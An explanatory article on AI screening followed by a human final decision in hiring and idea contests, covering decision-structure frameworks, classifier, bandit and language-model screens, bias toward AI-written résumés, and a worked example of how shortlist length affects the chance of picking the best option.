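# AI Screening with a Human Final Decision: Effects on Interpretability, Speed and Replicability

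## What the two-stage design is and what it promises

AI screening with a human final decision is a way of choosing in two stages. In the first, called the screen, an AI system scores a large set of options, then removes some or ranks them. In the second, a person makes the final choice from the remaining options, called the shortlist. If there are n options at the start and k on the shortlist, the screen passes on a share of k/n. Employers use this design to fill jobs, and organisers of innovation contests use it to sort submitted ideas.

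Suppose a company advertises one job and receives 600 applications. An AI system scores them all against the job description and passes 30 to the hiring manager, who reads them, interviews 8 people and makes one offer. Here n is 600, k is 30, and the screen passes on 5% of applications. The AI system rejects 570 people before anyone has read their applications, and the manager rejects 29, so the AI system makes about 95% of the rejections.

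That share depends heavily on k. Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication for HR executives, describes an almost identical case in which the AI system removes 450 of 600 applicants and the manager reviews the other 150, interviews 8 and makes one offer. The screen then accounts for about 75% of the rejections, yet most firms would describe both processes in the same words. Interviewing 8 of 600 applicants is a fairly low rate. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, in which about 5 in 100 applications led to an interview.

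*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides the process into parsing (extracting structured facts from free-form résumés), representation learning (turning those facts into numbers a model can compare), scoring, short-listing and the final decision. Software does everything up to the shortlist. HR professionals make the final decision for accountability and legal compliance, since the EU's AI Act treats recruitment screening as a high-risk use.

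An idea contest can use the same design, with submissions in place of applicants. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs contests for solutions to social problems. In it, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 global health challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons. Lane (2025) argues in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, the paper behind the experiment, that AI can standardise judgements on objective criteria while subjective ones still need people. Contests involve both kinds of criteria, since whether an entry is complete is close to a matter of fact but whether it is promising is a matter of judgement. Unlike in the hiring example, people still evaluated the entries themselves, so GPT-4 could influence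 screeners but could not prevent them from seeing an entry.

### Where the design sits among the alternatives

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) compares human and AI decision making on five factors: how specific the search space is, how interpretable the process and outcome are, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision must be made, and how replicable it is. From this it derives three categories of structure: full delegation to AI, sequences in which AI hands over to humans or humans to AI, and aggregation of human and AI decisions. The article is a common starting point for this literature and, according to the University of Lausanne, was among its journal's ten most cited recent articles in 2021 data.

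The specificity of the search space, the least familiar of the five factors, is how exactly someone has to define the characteristics of an acceptable option. A specific definition would be "holds a payroll certificate and has five years' experience" rather than "will lift the team." *A Contingent Approach to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Carpanese, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, examines the structures factor by factor. The table applies them to the hiring example.

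| Structure | With the 600 applications | Where it fits, according to Carpanese |
|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | The AI system scores all 600 and makes the offer | Large sets, precise criteria, urgent decisions; people give up interpretability |
| AI-to-human sequence | The AI system passes on 30 and the manager chooses | Large sets, precise criteria; slower and less replicable, but easier to interpret |
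| Human-to-AI sequence | The manager picks a few by hand and the AI system evaluates them | Small sets with a lot of data on each option |
| Aggregation | Managers and the AI system each judge, and a rule such as majority voting or averaging combines the results | Investment decisions, where AI takes the numbers and people take ethics and reputation |

The two-stage design is the AI-to-human sequence. Carpanese also names its main risk: the AI system may eliminate eligible options, and the person never learns that they existed. A removal of this sort is a false rejection. Aggregation avoids it as long as people judge every option, which is exactly what an employer with 600 applications wants to avoid. (Shrestha later returned to aggregation: Choudhary, Marchetti, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, identify conditions under which combining the two sets of judgements can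 still work.)

It is less clear whether the person making the final decision repeats the AI system's task or does a different one. Carpanese matches the AI-to-human sequence to an arrangement studied by Jain, Garg and Khera in 2023, in which a person repeats the AI's task as a second opinion. Of the arrangements they compared, that one produced the lowest perceived trust. But a manager who interviews eight people isn't really repeating a résumé scan. Interviewing looks more like another of their arrangements, in which the person uses the AI's output to do a different task, and they found that people in that arrangement were clear about their roles. Real hiring contains some of both, because the manager rereads 30 résumés that the AI system has already scored and then learns new things in the interviews.

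The framework's ratings are expectations, not measurements, because they come from conceptual comparison. The framework also predates the language models that many screens now use. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, notes that such models can extract unstated requirements from a job description and explain a score criterion by criterion. This probably reduces the need for precise criteria. An AI system can now also give reasons of a sort, which used to be the person's contribution, but even a fluent explanation may not reflect how the system produced the score.

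### Three properties and two kinds of error

Interpretability is how well people can explain a decision. If the runner-up asks why she lost, the manager can tell her that the other finalist had already moved a company from one payroll system to another. But the manager may only be able to offer a score and a cut-off to any of the 570 who ask.

Speed here means the time from the closing date to the offer. If a manager needs two minutes per application, reading 600 takes 20 hours and reading 30 takes one, so the screen saves 19 hours. It does not shorten the eight interviews, and extra work at the human stage can use up some of the saved time.

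Replicability is how likely the same inputs are to give the same outcome if the decision is made again. If the same 600 applications go through the same screen next week and a different manager gets the shortlist, the same 30 names may come back but a different person may get the job. It is easy to show that the shortlist is repeatable and then claim, without evidence, that the hire is too.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. A manager who rates an application 8 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Friday is noisy, and so is a pair of managers who pick different people from the same 30 applicants. Bias is an error in the same direction across cases, such as a screen that marks down every résumé with a gap for childcare.

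Noise lowers replicability, but bias does not. A screen that rejects the same carers on every run is perfectly replicable, so the consistency of AI scores is no evidence that they are right. Noise and bias also interact when an algorithm learns from past human decisions. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a formal model in which the algorithm can shed the bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes let through people they would usually reject, which creates records of how those people did. Consistently biased recruiters leave no such records, and the algorithm copies or worsens their bias. In Cowgill's field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, the candidates chosen by the machine-learning tool were 14% more likely to pass interviews.

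### Three different jobs under the name of screening

People use "AI screening" to mean at least three things. An AI system can remove options, so that a manager can see only 30 of 600 applications. It can rank them, so that the manager can still open any of the 600. Or it can only gather information, for instance by interviewing applicants and writing reports, and leave all the sorting to people.

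Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Evaluating a screen that removes options requires finding out how good the rejected ones were, which almost never happens in ordinary hiring because nobody interviews rejected applicants. Evaluating a ranking requires checking whether the order is sound and how strongly it influences the manager, who may simply follow it. Evaluating an AI interviewer requires checking whether the interview reveals something that the résumé did not.

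*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalist sets chosen with the help of AI interview reports had final-interview pass rates about 20 percentage points higher than sets chosen from résumés. This large gap supports using AI to gather information, particularly in early-career technical hiring, where résumés are weak signals. It does not show that an AI system reading résumés would pick a good 30 out of 600. If anything, it counts against that, because the screen in the running example has only the résumés to work with.

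Zhao and Wei complain that a single "AI match score" covers several distinct decisions, which makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. They grade systems by what each system is allowed to do (observe, recommend, prepare or execute), and they found that none of the 40 works they coded establishes that AI can safely make the final employment decision.

In practice the jobs overlap. If the manager has 600 ranked names and time to review 30, the ranking removes 570 people without formally rejecting anyone. Chief Talent Officer describes a gradual change in which a tool summarises résumés, then ranks them, then somebody sets a cut-off because the volume is overwhelming, and finally the cut-off triggers automatic rejection emails. No one approves the change as a whole. This is a practitioner's illustration, not a measurement, but each step is a small settings change that would be easy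 to miss.

### The promise

The case for the design is a division of labour. The AI system applies one standard to hundreds of options quickly, and the person supplies reasons and takes responsibility. The UK's data protection regulator, in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026), accepts the AI half of this, writing that automated tools can let employers handle high volumes consistently and quickly. It is really four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

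1. The company reaches an offer sooner than it would if the manager read all 600 applications, counting the time the manager spends on the AI system's output.
2. The same applications produce the same shortlist, and this makes the final hire more repeatable too.
3. The manager can explain the outcome, including to people who lost at the screen.
4. The manager can change the outcome, and so can fairly answer for it.

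None of these four amounts to complementarity, where the AI system and the person together choose better than either would alone, so an employer could get all four and still hire worse people.

Employers seem to care most about the first claim. iCIMS (2026), a recruitment software vendor, surveyed more than 400 US talent acquisition staff with Aptitude Research. Half named efficiency as their main goal for AI, and 28% named better decisions. The second claim fits poorly with the 2019 framework because, according to Carpanese, replicability falls once a person chooses from the AI system's shortlist.

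Regulators have questioned the fourth. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of these employers thought their tools merely supported decisions. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, says that having a recruiter review the shortlist at some point is often not enough. A person must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, and must have the authority and competence to change it. The manager in the running example can do this for 30 applicants but not for the other 570. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so its finding shows that the problem exists but not how widespread it is.

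### How common it is

Estimates of AI use in recruitment vary widely depending on who is surveyed. SHRM, the US association for HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found 27% using AI in recruiting and 39% using it anywhere in HR, rising to 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Resume Genius (2026), a company that helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and reported 87% using AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% using it to screen résumés. TechRadar's *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* covers research by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley, which found that 36% of employers globally, and 55% in the UK, did not use AI in recruitment.

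Few surveys separate removing candidates from ranking them, but an earlier Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers did (Bramwell, 2026, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). Of those managers, 32% said AI ranked or recommended candidates and people made every final decision, 19% said it screened some candidates out under rules that people had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review. Another 22% used it only for administration, which brings the total using AI to 79%. Removing candidates before the manager sees them was therefore a minority practice, at perhaps a fifth to a quarter of firms.

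Singapore has the most detailed figures on sign-off. The Straits Times' *Nearly half of Singapore employers use AI for recruitment and hiring* reports that the Singapore National Employers Federation surveyed 1,000 employers in June and July 2026, and 655 of them reported nearly 3,000 uses of AI in HR. According to The Business Times' *近半数在人力资源领域使用人工智能的雇主将其用于招聘* (2026), AI only informed decisions in 14% of uses, recommended options in 36%, decided subject to a person's approval in 35%, and decided without prior approval in 15%. The federation's claim that human judgement stays central fairly describes the first three groups, which make up 85% of uses. CNA's *Most firms now use AI in HR processes* reports that 73% of the uses without sign-off were routine or high-volume tasks, and the federation's examples of such tasks are résumé screening and skills assessment.

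## How the AI screens applications and ideas

A screen needs an input, a rule that turns the input into a score, and a cut-off that separates passes from rejections. The input can be a résumé, a set of test results or the text of an idea. Most disputes about AI screening concern the scoring rule, because it depends on what its builders count as a good option, which they can rarely measure directly.

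An employer can set the cut-off as a number of places, so that, for example, the 30 highest-scoring applications go through however strong the pool is. It can also set a minimum score, in which case the length of the shortlist depends on who applies.

### Classifiers trained on past cases

The hiring-test vendor pymetrics built its screens as classifiers, models that learn to tell two groups apart from examples of each. These screens are unusually well documented because *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

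Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games, 12 of which were the same for every position. pymetrics had built the games to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The model used many features of how applicants played and nothing from their résumés. pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the person applied to another of its positions within 330 days, so a poor performance could also hurt later applications.

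For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 meant "recommend" and lower scores meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

It matters that the negative examples were random people. They had not done the job badly, and some of them might have done it very well. So the score measured how far an applicant played like the firm's current staff rather than like any other pymetrics user. That tells an employer something about future performance only if the 50 employees were good at their jobs and the games picked up the reason why. Choosing those employees was the main way an employer could influence the model, and a firm that nominated whoever was free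 that week would have got a screen for resembling whoever was free that week. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game results predicted performance, and they cite earlier critics who doubted it. (pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model, though the audit still found racial disparities at some positions.)

An average position drew 2,404 applications, of which about 1,400 would pass the 0.5 cut-off, far more than anyone will interview. Some clients split the "recommend" group in two and showed managers the result as red, yellow and green. Others used five tiers. A manager who opens only the green applications is in effect using a stricter cut-off than 0.5.

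### Algorithms that explore uncertain candidates

A firm learns how applicants do at interview only if it interviews them. A screen that learns from those results will have a lot of data on the kinds of people the firm already interviews and little on anyone else, and if it always picks the safest-looking applicants, it will never get data on the others. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats this as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, where a gambler has to divide her money between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines she has hardly tried.

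Their data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and 90% of interviews led to no hire.

Li and colleagues trained their model to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer, using only applicants who had reached an interview. That left 2,617 of the 48,719 people who applied before 2018. Some vendors instead train a model to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview. This gives them plenty of data, because the outcome is known for every applicant, but the model learns to imitate recruiters. Others predict who gets hired and count everyone without an interview as a failure, which assumes that recruiters never turn away anyone good.

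The researchers built two models and ran both on the applications from 2018 and 2019. The standard model was a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from the applicant's degrees, work history, referral status and demographics. It was not very accurate. It ranked an interviewee who got the job above one who did not 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The exploring model started from the same estimate and added a bonus for uncertainty:

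score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty here measures how far an applicant's characteristics lie from those in the training data, with most weight on characteristics that seldom vary there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a finance graduate has an estimated chance of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and a theatre graduate has 0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.08. The standard model ranks the finance graduate higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives scores of 0.24 and 0.31, and ranks the theatre graduate higher. After every 100 applicants, both models updated on the results of the people they had picked, where available, so the bonus for theatre graduates would shrink as the model gathered more data on them.

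The table compares the people each method would have sent to interview.

| Among those picked for interview | Human recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters on hires. The standard model did slightly better than the exploring one, as one would expect over 16 months, since exploration lowers results at first and improves them later. If the firm's data had been rich and its needs stable, exploration might never have made up for the early loss. But the standard model also more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Li and colleagues believe most commercial hiring algorithms are standard models, and they found no reports of firms using bandit methods. Amazon once built a résumé screen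 that penalised the word "women", as in the captain of a women's team, which was a cruder failure of the same kind.

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because most of the people the models picked never had an interview, so nobody knows whether the firm would have hired them. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from interviewees with similar records. This works only if the recruiters had not spotted something in the résumés that the data lacks. The recruiters never met the applicants, but they did have some information that the models lacked. For example, they saw the name of the university, while the models had only its rank.

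The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of generosity passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. If recruiters could sense hidden quality, the people whom strict recruiters passed should have done better at interview, but they did no better. This makes the estimates fairly believable, although they come from old records and not from a live trial. Whether someone was hired was also the firm's own decision, so the models would have learned any bias its interviewers had. Performance ratings and promotions were available for only a few hires, and among them higher model scores tended to go with better outcomes.

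### Language models as graders

A language model can screen without any past cases. The employer writes a prompt containing the job description or a list of criteria, adds the application, and asks for a verdict. In the MIT Solve contest, Lane and her co-authors gave GPT-4 the organisers' standard rubric and had it list the criteria each failed entry had missed. In other set-ups, the model is given two applications and picks the stronger, or is given ten and ranks the best four. An entry's result then depends on who else applied, whereas with a rubric it should depend on that entry alone.

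Having a language model grade résumés is much easier to set up than the pymetrics approach, since the firm doesn't need 50 employees or any games. But the score doesn't estimate anything in particular. When the standard model in *Hiring as Exploration* gives applicants a 20% chance of being hired, the firm can later check whether about one in five of them were. When a language model gives a résumé 82 out of 100, there is no particular outcome to check the 82 against, and a cut-off of 80 is arbitrary. The firm could compare the grades with later performance, but it would have to collect the same kind of data that a classifier needs.

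The employer also sets only part of the criteria. Where the prompt is vague ("strong communicator"), the model relies on patterns from its training text. Researchers have found, for example, that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, and that some favour whichever option comes first or second in the prompt. An employer can deal with the order bias by shuffling the applications, but the length bias is harder to correct because a longer résumé sometimes does contain more useful information.

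### Why the best bets can make a poor shortlist

Apart from the exploring model, all these screens are designed to put the options with the highest expected quality at the top. That is the right approach if the top option is chosen without further review, but it can be wrong if a person is going to look more closely at several of them.

Suppose candidate A is certain to be worth 70 to the firm, and candidate B is equally likely to be worth 50 or 85. B's average is 67.5, so someone choosing without an interview should take A. Now suppose both are shortlisted and the interview reveals B's true value. The manager hires B if B is worth 85 and A if B is worth 50. The expected result is (85 + 70) / 2 = 77.5, which is 7.5 more than hiring A without an interview, even though B's average is lower than A's value.

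Suppose there is also a candidate C, who is certain to be worth 69, and the shortlist has two places. A screen that ranks by average picks A and C, and the manager ends up with 70. A shortlist of A and B would have given 77.5 on average. Interviewing C doesn't help, because nothing the manager could learn would put C ahead of A.

This depends on the interview being informative. If the manager judges B correctly from the interview only 80% of the time, the expected result falls to 74. If accuracy is below about 57%, the manager does best to ignore the interview and take A, so shortlisting B adds no value.

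*Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Xu and Zhang) distinguishes selection, which is picking the winner, from screening, which is picking whom to interview. For selection, an algorithm should rank candidates by their expected quality given the application, E(y | x). For screening, it should rank them by E(y | y ≥ y₀, x), their expected quality given the application and that they clear the bar y₀ at interview. Candidates who fail the interview use up a slot but don't affect the quality of the people hired, so the calculation leaves out their quality.

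In one example, Alice's quality is spread around 5, while Bob's is equally likely to be spread around 3 or around 6, for an average of 4.5. Alice is the better choice under selection because her average is higher. Under screening with a bar of 4.5, Bob is the better choice because he averages 6.1 when he passes, compared with 5.5 for Alice.

Taken literally, this rule would put someone with a one in a hundred chance of being brilliant at the top of the list, because the simple version assumes that interviews take few resources. Xu and Zhang drop this assumption in their experiments, where the number of interviews is limited.

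They focus mainly on algorithms that must pass minority and majority candidates at similar rates without knowing who belongs to which group. Such an algorithm adds points for candidates whose other data suggest they belong to the minority. If it is designed to make the final selection, it can pass over a strong candidate whose group is unclear in favour of a weaker one who is easier to classify. In simulations, algorithms that picked the winners directly under this rule lost an average of 17.7% in quality compared with an ideal chooser who knew everyone's group. When the algorithm screened candidates and an interview followed, the average loss was 1.8%.

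Xu and Zhang then tested both targets as screens on test results and supervisor ratings for 7,890 employees in entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The final stage hired 10% of candidates. To reach 90% of the best possible quality, the algorithm built for selection had to send 27% of candidates to interview. The one built for screening had to send only 24%, which cut interview costs by 11%. With 1,000 applicants, that means 240 interviews instead of 270. At other quality levels, the saving ranged from 6% to 14%.

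An 11% saving is substantial for changing only what the model predicts, but it was found under a strict fairness rule that requires equal pass rates for both groups. It also assumes perfect interviews, and the arithmetic for A and B suggests that the advantage shrinks as interviews get noisier. The data include only people who already worked for the company, not applicants it rejected. The experiment changed what the model was trained to predict, so it doesn't show whether an employer would get a similar saving by rewording a prompt from "pick the best ten" to "pick ten worth interviewing", though that would be easy to try.

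An exploration bonus also helps people like B, but for a different reason. Li and colleagues reward uncertainty because the firm will learn something useful for the next vacancy, whereas Xu and Zhang reward it because B might be the best person for the current one.

### Screening ideas and research proposals

Idea contests are useful for studying screening because experts sometimes rate every entry, so researchers can count the good ideas that a screen would have rejected. Hyve, a company that runs contests for firms such as Lufthansa, Vodafone and Volkswagen, had records of 21 such contests with 4,191 ideas. In each, experts rated all the ideas and drew up a shortlist of 12 to 30, and a jury then picked the winners. Bell, Pescher, Tellis and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Can AI Help in Ideation?* to test whether a model could do the initial screening.

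Bell and colleagues counted an idea as good if it had reached the experts' shortlist. They trained their models on 20 contests, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this until they had predicted all 21. The inputs were 14 measures of the text and of the author's links to other participants, such as the number of words, how unusual the word combinations were, and whether the people the author had commented on also commented on each other. These models are much simpler than a language model, and the best version usually needed only one of the 14 measures.

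Hyve's director had said clients would be satisfied if screening removed 25% of ideas while losing at most 15% of the good ones, or removed 50% while losing at most 30%. The best model removed 44% of ideas and lost 14% of the good ones, whereas removing 44% at random would lose about 44% of the good ones. None of the models could match the experts in picking the best ideas, so the result supports using the models only to remove weak ideas.

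For organisers unwilling to lose a winner, Bell and colleagues offer a two-step method that removed 21% of ideas and no first-place winners. However, they chose the first step by trying 3,283 combinations of measures and thresholds on the same contests, and with that many attempts some combination was likely to keep all the winners by luck.

A 22nd contest gives a better test, because the models had not seen it. A consumer goods company collected 2,947 ideas, and its own experts shortlisted 54 and funded five. The company then paid Hyve's experts to screen all the ideas again without knowing the first result. They kept 1,125, but rejected four of the five funded ideas. The model removed the same share, 62%, and kept all five. This result is striking, but it rests on only five ideas. A slightly higher cut-off would have started to lose them, and nobody would have known in advance where to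 set it. Measured against the whole internal shortlist, the model removed 61% of all ideas and lost 24% of the shortlisted ones.

Research funders have also tried AI screening, with more at stake per entry. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes a pilot at Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, in which an algorithm detects immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. According to Science|Business, the foundation used a specially trained language model to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two human reviewers checked whether the rejections were fair. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports a similar share for 2025, when the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications, and says the foundation trained the model on successful applications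 from earlier years.

The check by two people makes this design safer than the usual one in hiring, where nobody looks at the rejected applications. It also takes little work compared with the peer review it replaces. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 guidelines, three or four peer reviewers read each proposal in the first round, so removing 122 proposals would save roughly 370 to 490 reviews.

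Judging whether the flags are accurate is harder, because most proposals fail anyway. According to CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*, the foundation received 800 proposals in 2026, evaluated 721, preselected 90 and funded 32, a success rate of 4%. The 79 proposals that dropped out before evaluation are not a count of AI rejections, since eligibility checks also remove proposals. At a 4% success rate, about 117 of 122 proposals flagged at random would go unfunded. A funder could test the flags by sending some of the flagged proposals to peer reviewers without telling them which ones were flagged. Science|Business reports that the foundation's evaluators are sceptical.

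### What happens to novel ideas

Both of these screens learned from past winners, so an idea unlike any past winner might be expected to do badly. In the Hyve contests one can see exactly how this happens. The one measure that the best model nearly always kept is called Word Atypicality. It compares the words in an idea with the words in all the other ideas in the same contest:

Word Atypicality = 1 − (words in both) / (words in either)

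A high score counts against an idea in the model. Suppose the other ideas in a contest use 1,000 different words between them. An idea with 60 different words, all of which appear in other ideas, scores 0.940. An idea with 60 different words, 20 of which appear in no other idea, scores 0.961. A short idea with 20 different words, 5 of which appear in no other idea, scores 0.985. So the model removes the short idea first, and between two ideas of the same length it removes the more original one.

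Bell and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it. They point out that many of the ideas with odd vocabulary were short, badly worked out or off topic. They also cite earlier research in which ideas that several people had thought of independently were more valuable, probably because a common idea reflects a common need. That may be right for a contest about airport services, but it is less reassuring when the sponsor wants something it has not thought of.

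The ratings from the contests give some support to the worry. Managers rated ideas with typical vocabulary as better communicated (a correlation of 0.31) and as having more sales potential (0.19). They also rated longer ideas higher on both counts, but as slightly less innovative. These correlations are small, and the one between length and innovativeness is tiny, but they suggest that the screen is mostly good at finding well-written ideas. The experts may also favor well-written ideas, as Bell and colleagues admit, and since the model learned from the experts' choices, the data cannot be used to separate good ideas from well-presented ones. It is also unknown how the rejected ideas would have done in the market.

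Something similar probably holds for the "la Caixa" model, because proposals from new fields will resemble past successes less than those from established fields. There may also be a feedback effect. If the foundation keeps adding each year's successful proposals to the training data, a growing share of that data will be proposals that an earlier version of the model let through. The human reviewers can break this loop only by rescuing proposals that look odd as well as ones that look obviously good.

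The exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* adds points for being unlike the familiar cases, whereas the Hyve model takes points away. Xu and Zhang's argument also supports exploration, since a strange idea often resembles candidate B in being probably poor, possibly excellent, and fairly easy to look into. An organiser who wants to keep the efficiency of the Hyve model could reserve a few places on the shortlist for long, well-developed ideas with unusual vocabulary, because high atypicality is least likely to mean sloppiness in those ideas.

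### Language models that favour their own text

Many applicants now write their résumés with language models, and many employers read them with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when the two meet. (This Xu is Jiannan Xu, not the Heng Xu of the paper on selection and screening.)

Researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. For each résumé, they removed the summary at the top and had a language model write a new one from the rest. The person's jobs, skills and education stayed the same. Then they showed the same model both summaries, in random order, and asked which was stronger.

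The models mostly chose their own summaries over human-written ones. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and complexity, the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the gap between the probabilities of choosing each summary, so a bias of 82% means that the model picked its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. To check whether the models' summaries were simply better, Xu and colleagues had 18 people compare pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The models tended to choose their own even when these people judged the human summary to be better.

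One study simulated résumé screening in 24 occupations to measure how a model's bias toward model-written résumés affects the shortlist. Each pool had ten résumés from five people, with one human-written and one model-written version per person. The model had to choose four, so without bias one would expect two of each. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in those such as agriculture.

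These percentages can be read in two ways. If 60% is a ratio, the model-written versions took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a gap in percentage points, which is how the same paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took about 3.5, and almost no human-written résumés made the shortlists in the worst-affected occupations. Either way, the screen made false rejections, because people lost places to others with identical qualifications.

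The effect may be smaller in real hiring. Real applicants differ in what they have done, and a ten-year difference in experience should outweigh the phrasing of a summary. In the head-to-head tests, the models saw only the summaries, the part of a résumé where style matters most. The models in the study are also old now. But the bias grew with model size, which is a bad sign for newer models. It also persisted, though it was usually weaker, in a more realistic test where the model only polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

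The evidence that these models prefer AI text to human text is much stronger than the evidence that applicants benefit from using the same model as the employer, which the paper's title suggests is what counts. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself over GPT-4o by 12% and over LLaMA 3.3 by 15.5%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Against the human judgements, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. So an applicant probably gains a lot by using a language model but not much by guessing which one the employer uses.

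If everyone draws that conclusion, the advantage disappears and the summary loses most of its information. In the meantime, applicants who cannot or will not use the tools lose out. Xu and colleagues also warn of lock-in, in which the dominant model's style becomes the norm for résumés.

Two remedies reduced the models' bias toward their own writing. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote among the main model and two very small models that showed little of this bias cut it to between 23% and 30% for all three.

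The vote looks like the better remedy, but two small models can outvote the large one whenever they agree, so the result now depends largely on them. A very small model may show little preference for its own writing because it is bad at telling one piece of writing from another. In that case, the vote would reduce the bias by making the shortlist more random. An employer who wants to use the vote should first check that the panel can still tell a strong résumé from a weak one. A simpler option is to leave out the summary and score only the parts of the résumé that state facts.

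## How many options the AI should pass on

For the best of 600 applicants to get the job, the screen has to pass her on and the manager then has to pick her. The chance of that happening is a product:

P(best option wins) = P(screen passes it on) × P(person picks it, once it is on the shortlist)

Suppose the screen sends the manager 30 applicants, and the best applicant is among them 80% of the time. If the manager picks her in half of those cases, the company hires its best applicant in 40% of searches. Better interviews could raise this to at most 80%, since the manager can't hire someone whose application he never sees. In the Hyve contests, the best model screened out 14% of the good ideas, so even a flawless jury could have found only 86% of them.

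A longer shortlist (a larger k) is more likely to include the best applicant, but it makes the manager less likely to pick her, because there are more people to mistake for her. It also takes longer to read and leaves more room for two managers to choose differently. It isn't obvious that any length in between should do better than both k = 1, where the AI system makes the decision, and k = n, where there is no screen.

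### Two imperfect rankings

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) shows that it can. In its model, n options have a true order from best to worst. The AI ranks them with some error and shows its top k to a person. The person also ranks the options with some error, and picks whichever of the k they rank highest. Only picking the best option counts as a success, so picking the runner-up is as bad as picking the worst.

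For the errors they use the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings from 1957. It makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order:

P(ranking) = e^(−φ·d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the ranker's accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is high, rankings with many mistakes almost never occur.

Donahue and her co-authors prove that if the AI and the person are equally accurate, make their errors independently, and k is 2, the pair finds the best option more often than either would alone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to every k from 2 to n − 1. It also allows several of the top options to have value, not just the best, as long as the AI and the person agree on the true order of those options.

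### Three applicants, worked through

In an example with three applicants, Rosa is truly the best, Sam is second and Tom is third. For both the AI and the manager, e^(−φ) is 0.5, so each extra pair in the wrong order halves the likelihood of a ranking. There are six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, Sam, Tom | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
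| Rosa, Tom, Sam | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| Sam, Rosa, Tom | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| Sam, Tom, Rosa | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| Tom, Rosa, Sam | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| Tom, Sam, Rosa | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The weights add up to 2.625, and dividing each weight by that total gives the probabilities. Rosa ranks first in the first two rows, so either party acting alone picks her with probability 0.381 + 0.190 = 0.571.

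Now suppose the AI passes on its top two candidates and the manager chooses between them. The AI drops whoever it ranks last, so there are three possible shortlists. The manager prefers Rosa to Sam in three of the six rankings, whose probabilities add up to 0.667, and prefers her to Tom in three rankings, whose probabilities add up to 0.762.

| Shortlist | Probability | Chance that the manager picks Rosa | Product |
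|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Sam | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.381 |
| Rosa and Tom | 0.286 | 0.762 | 0.218 |
| Sam and Tom | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.599 |

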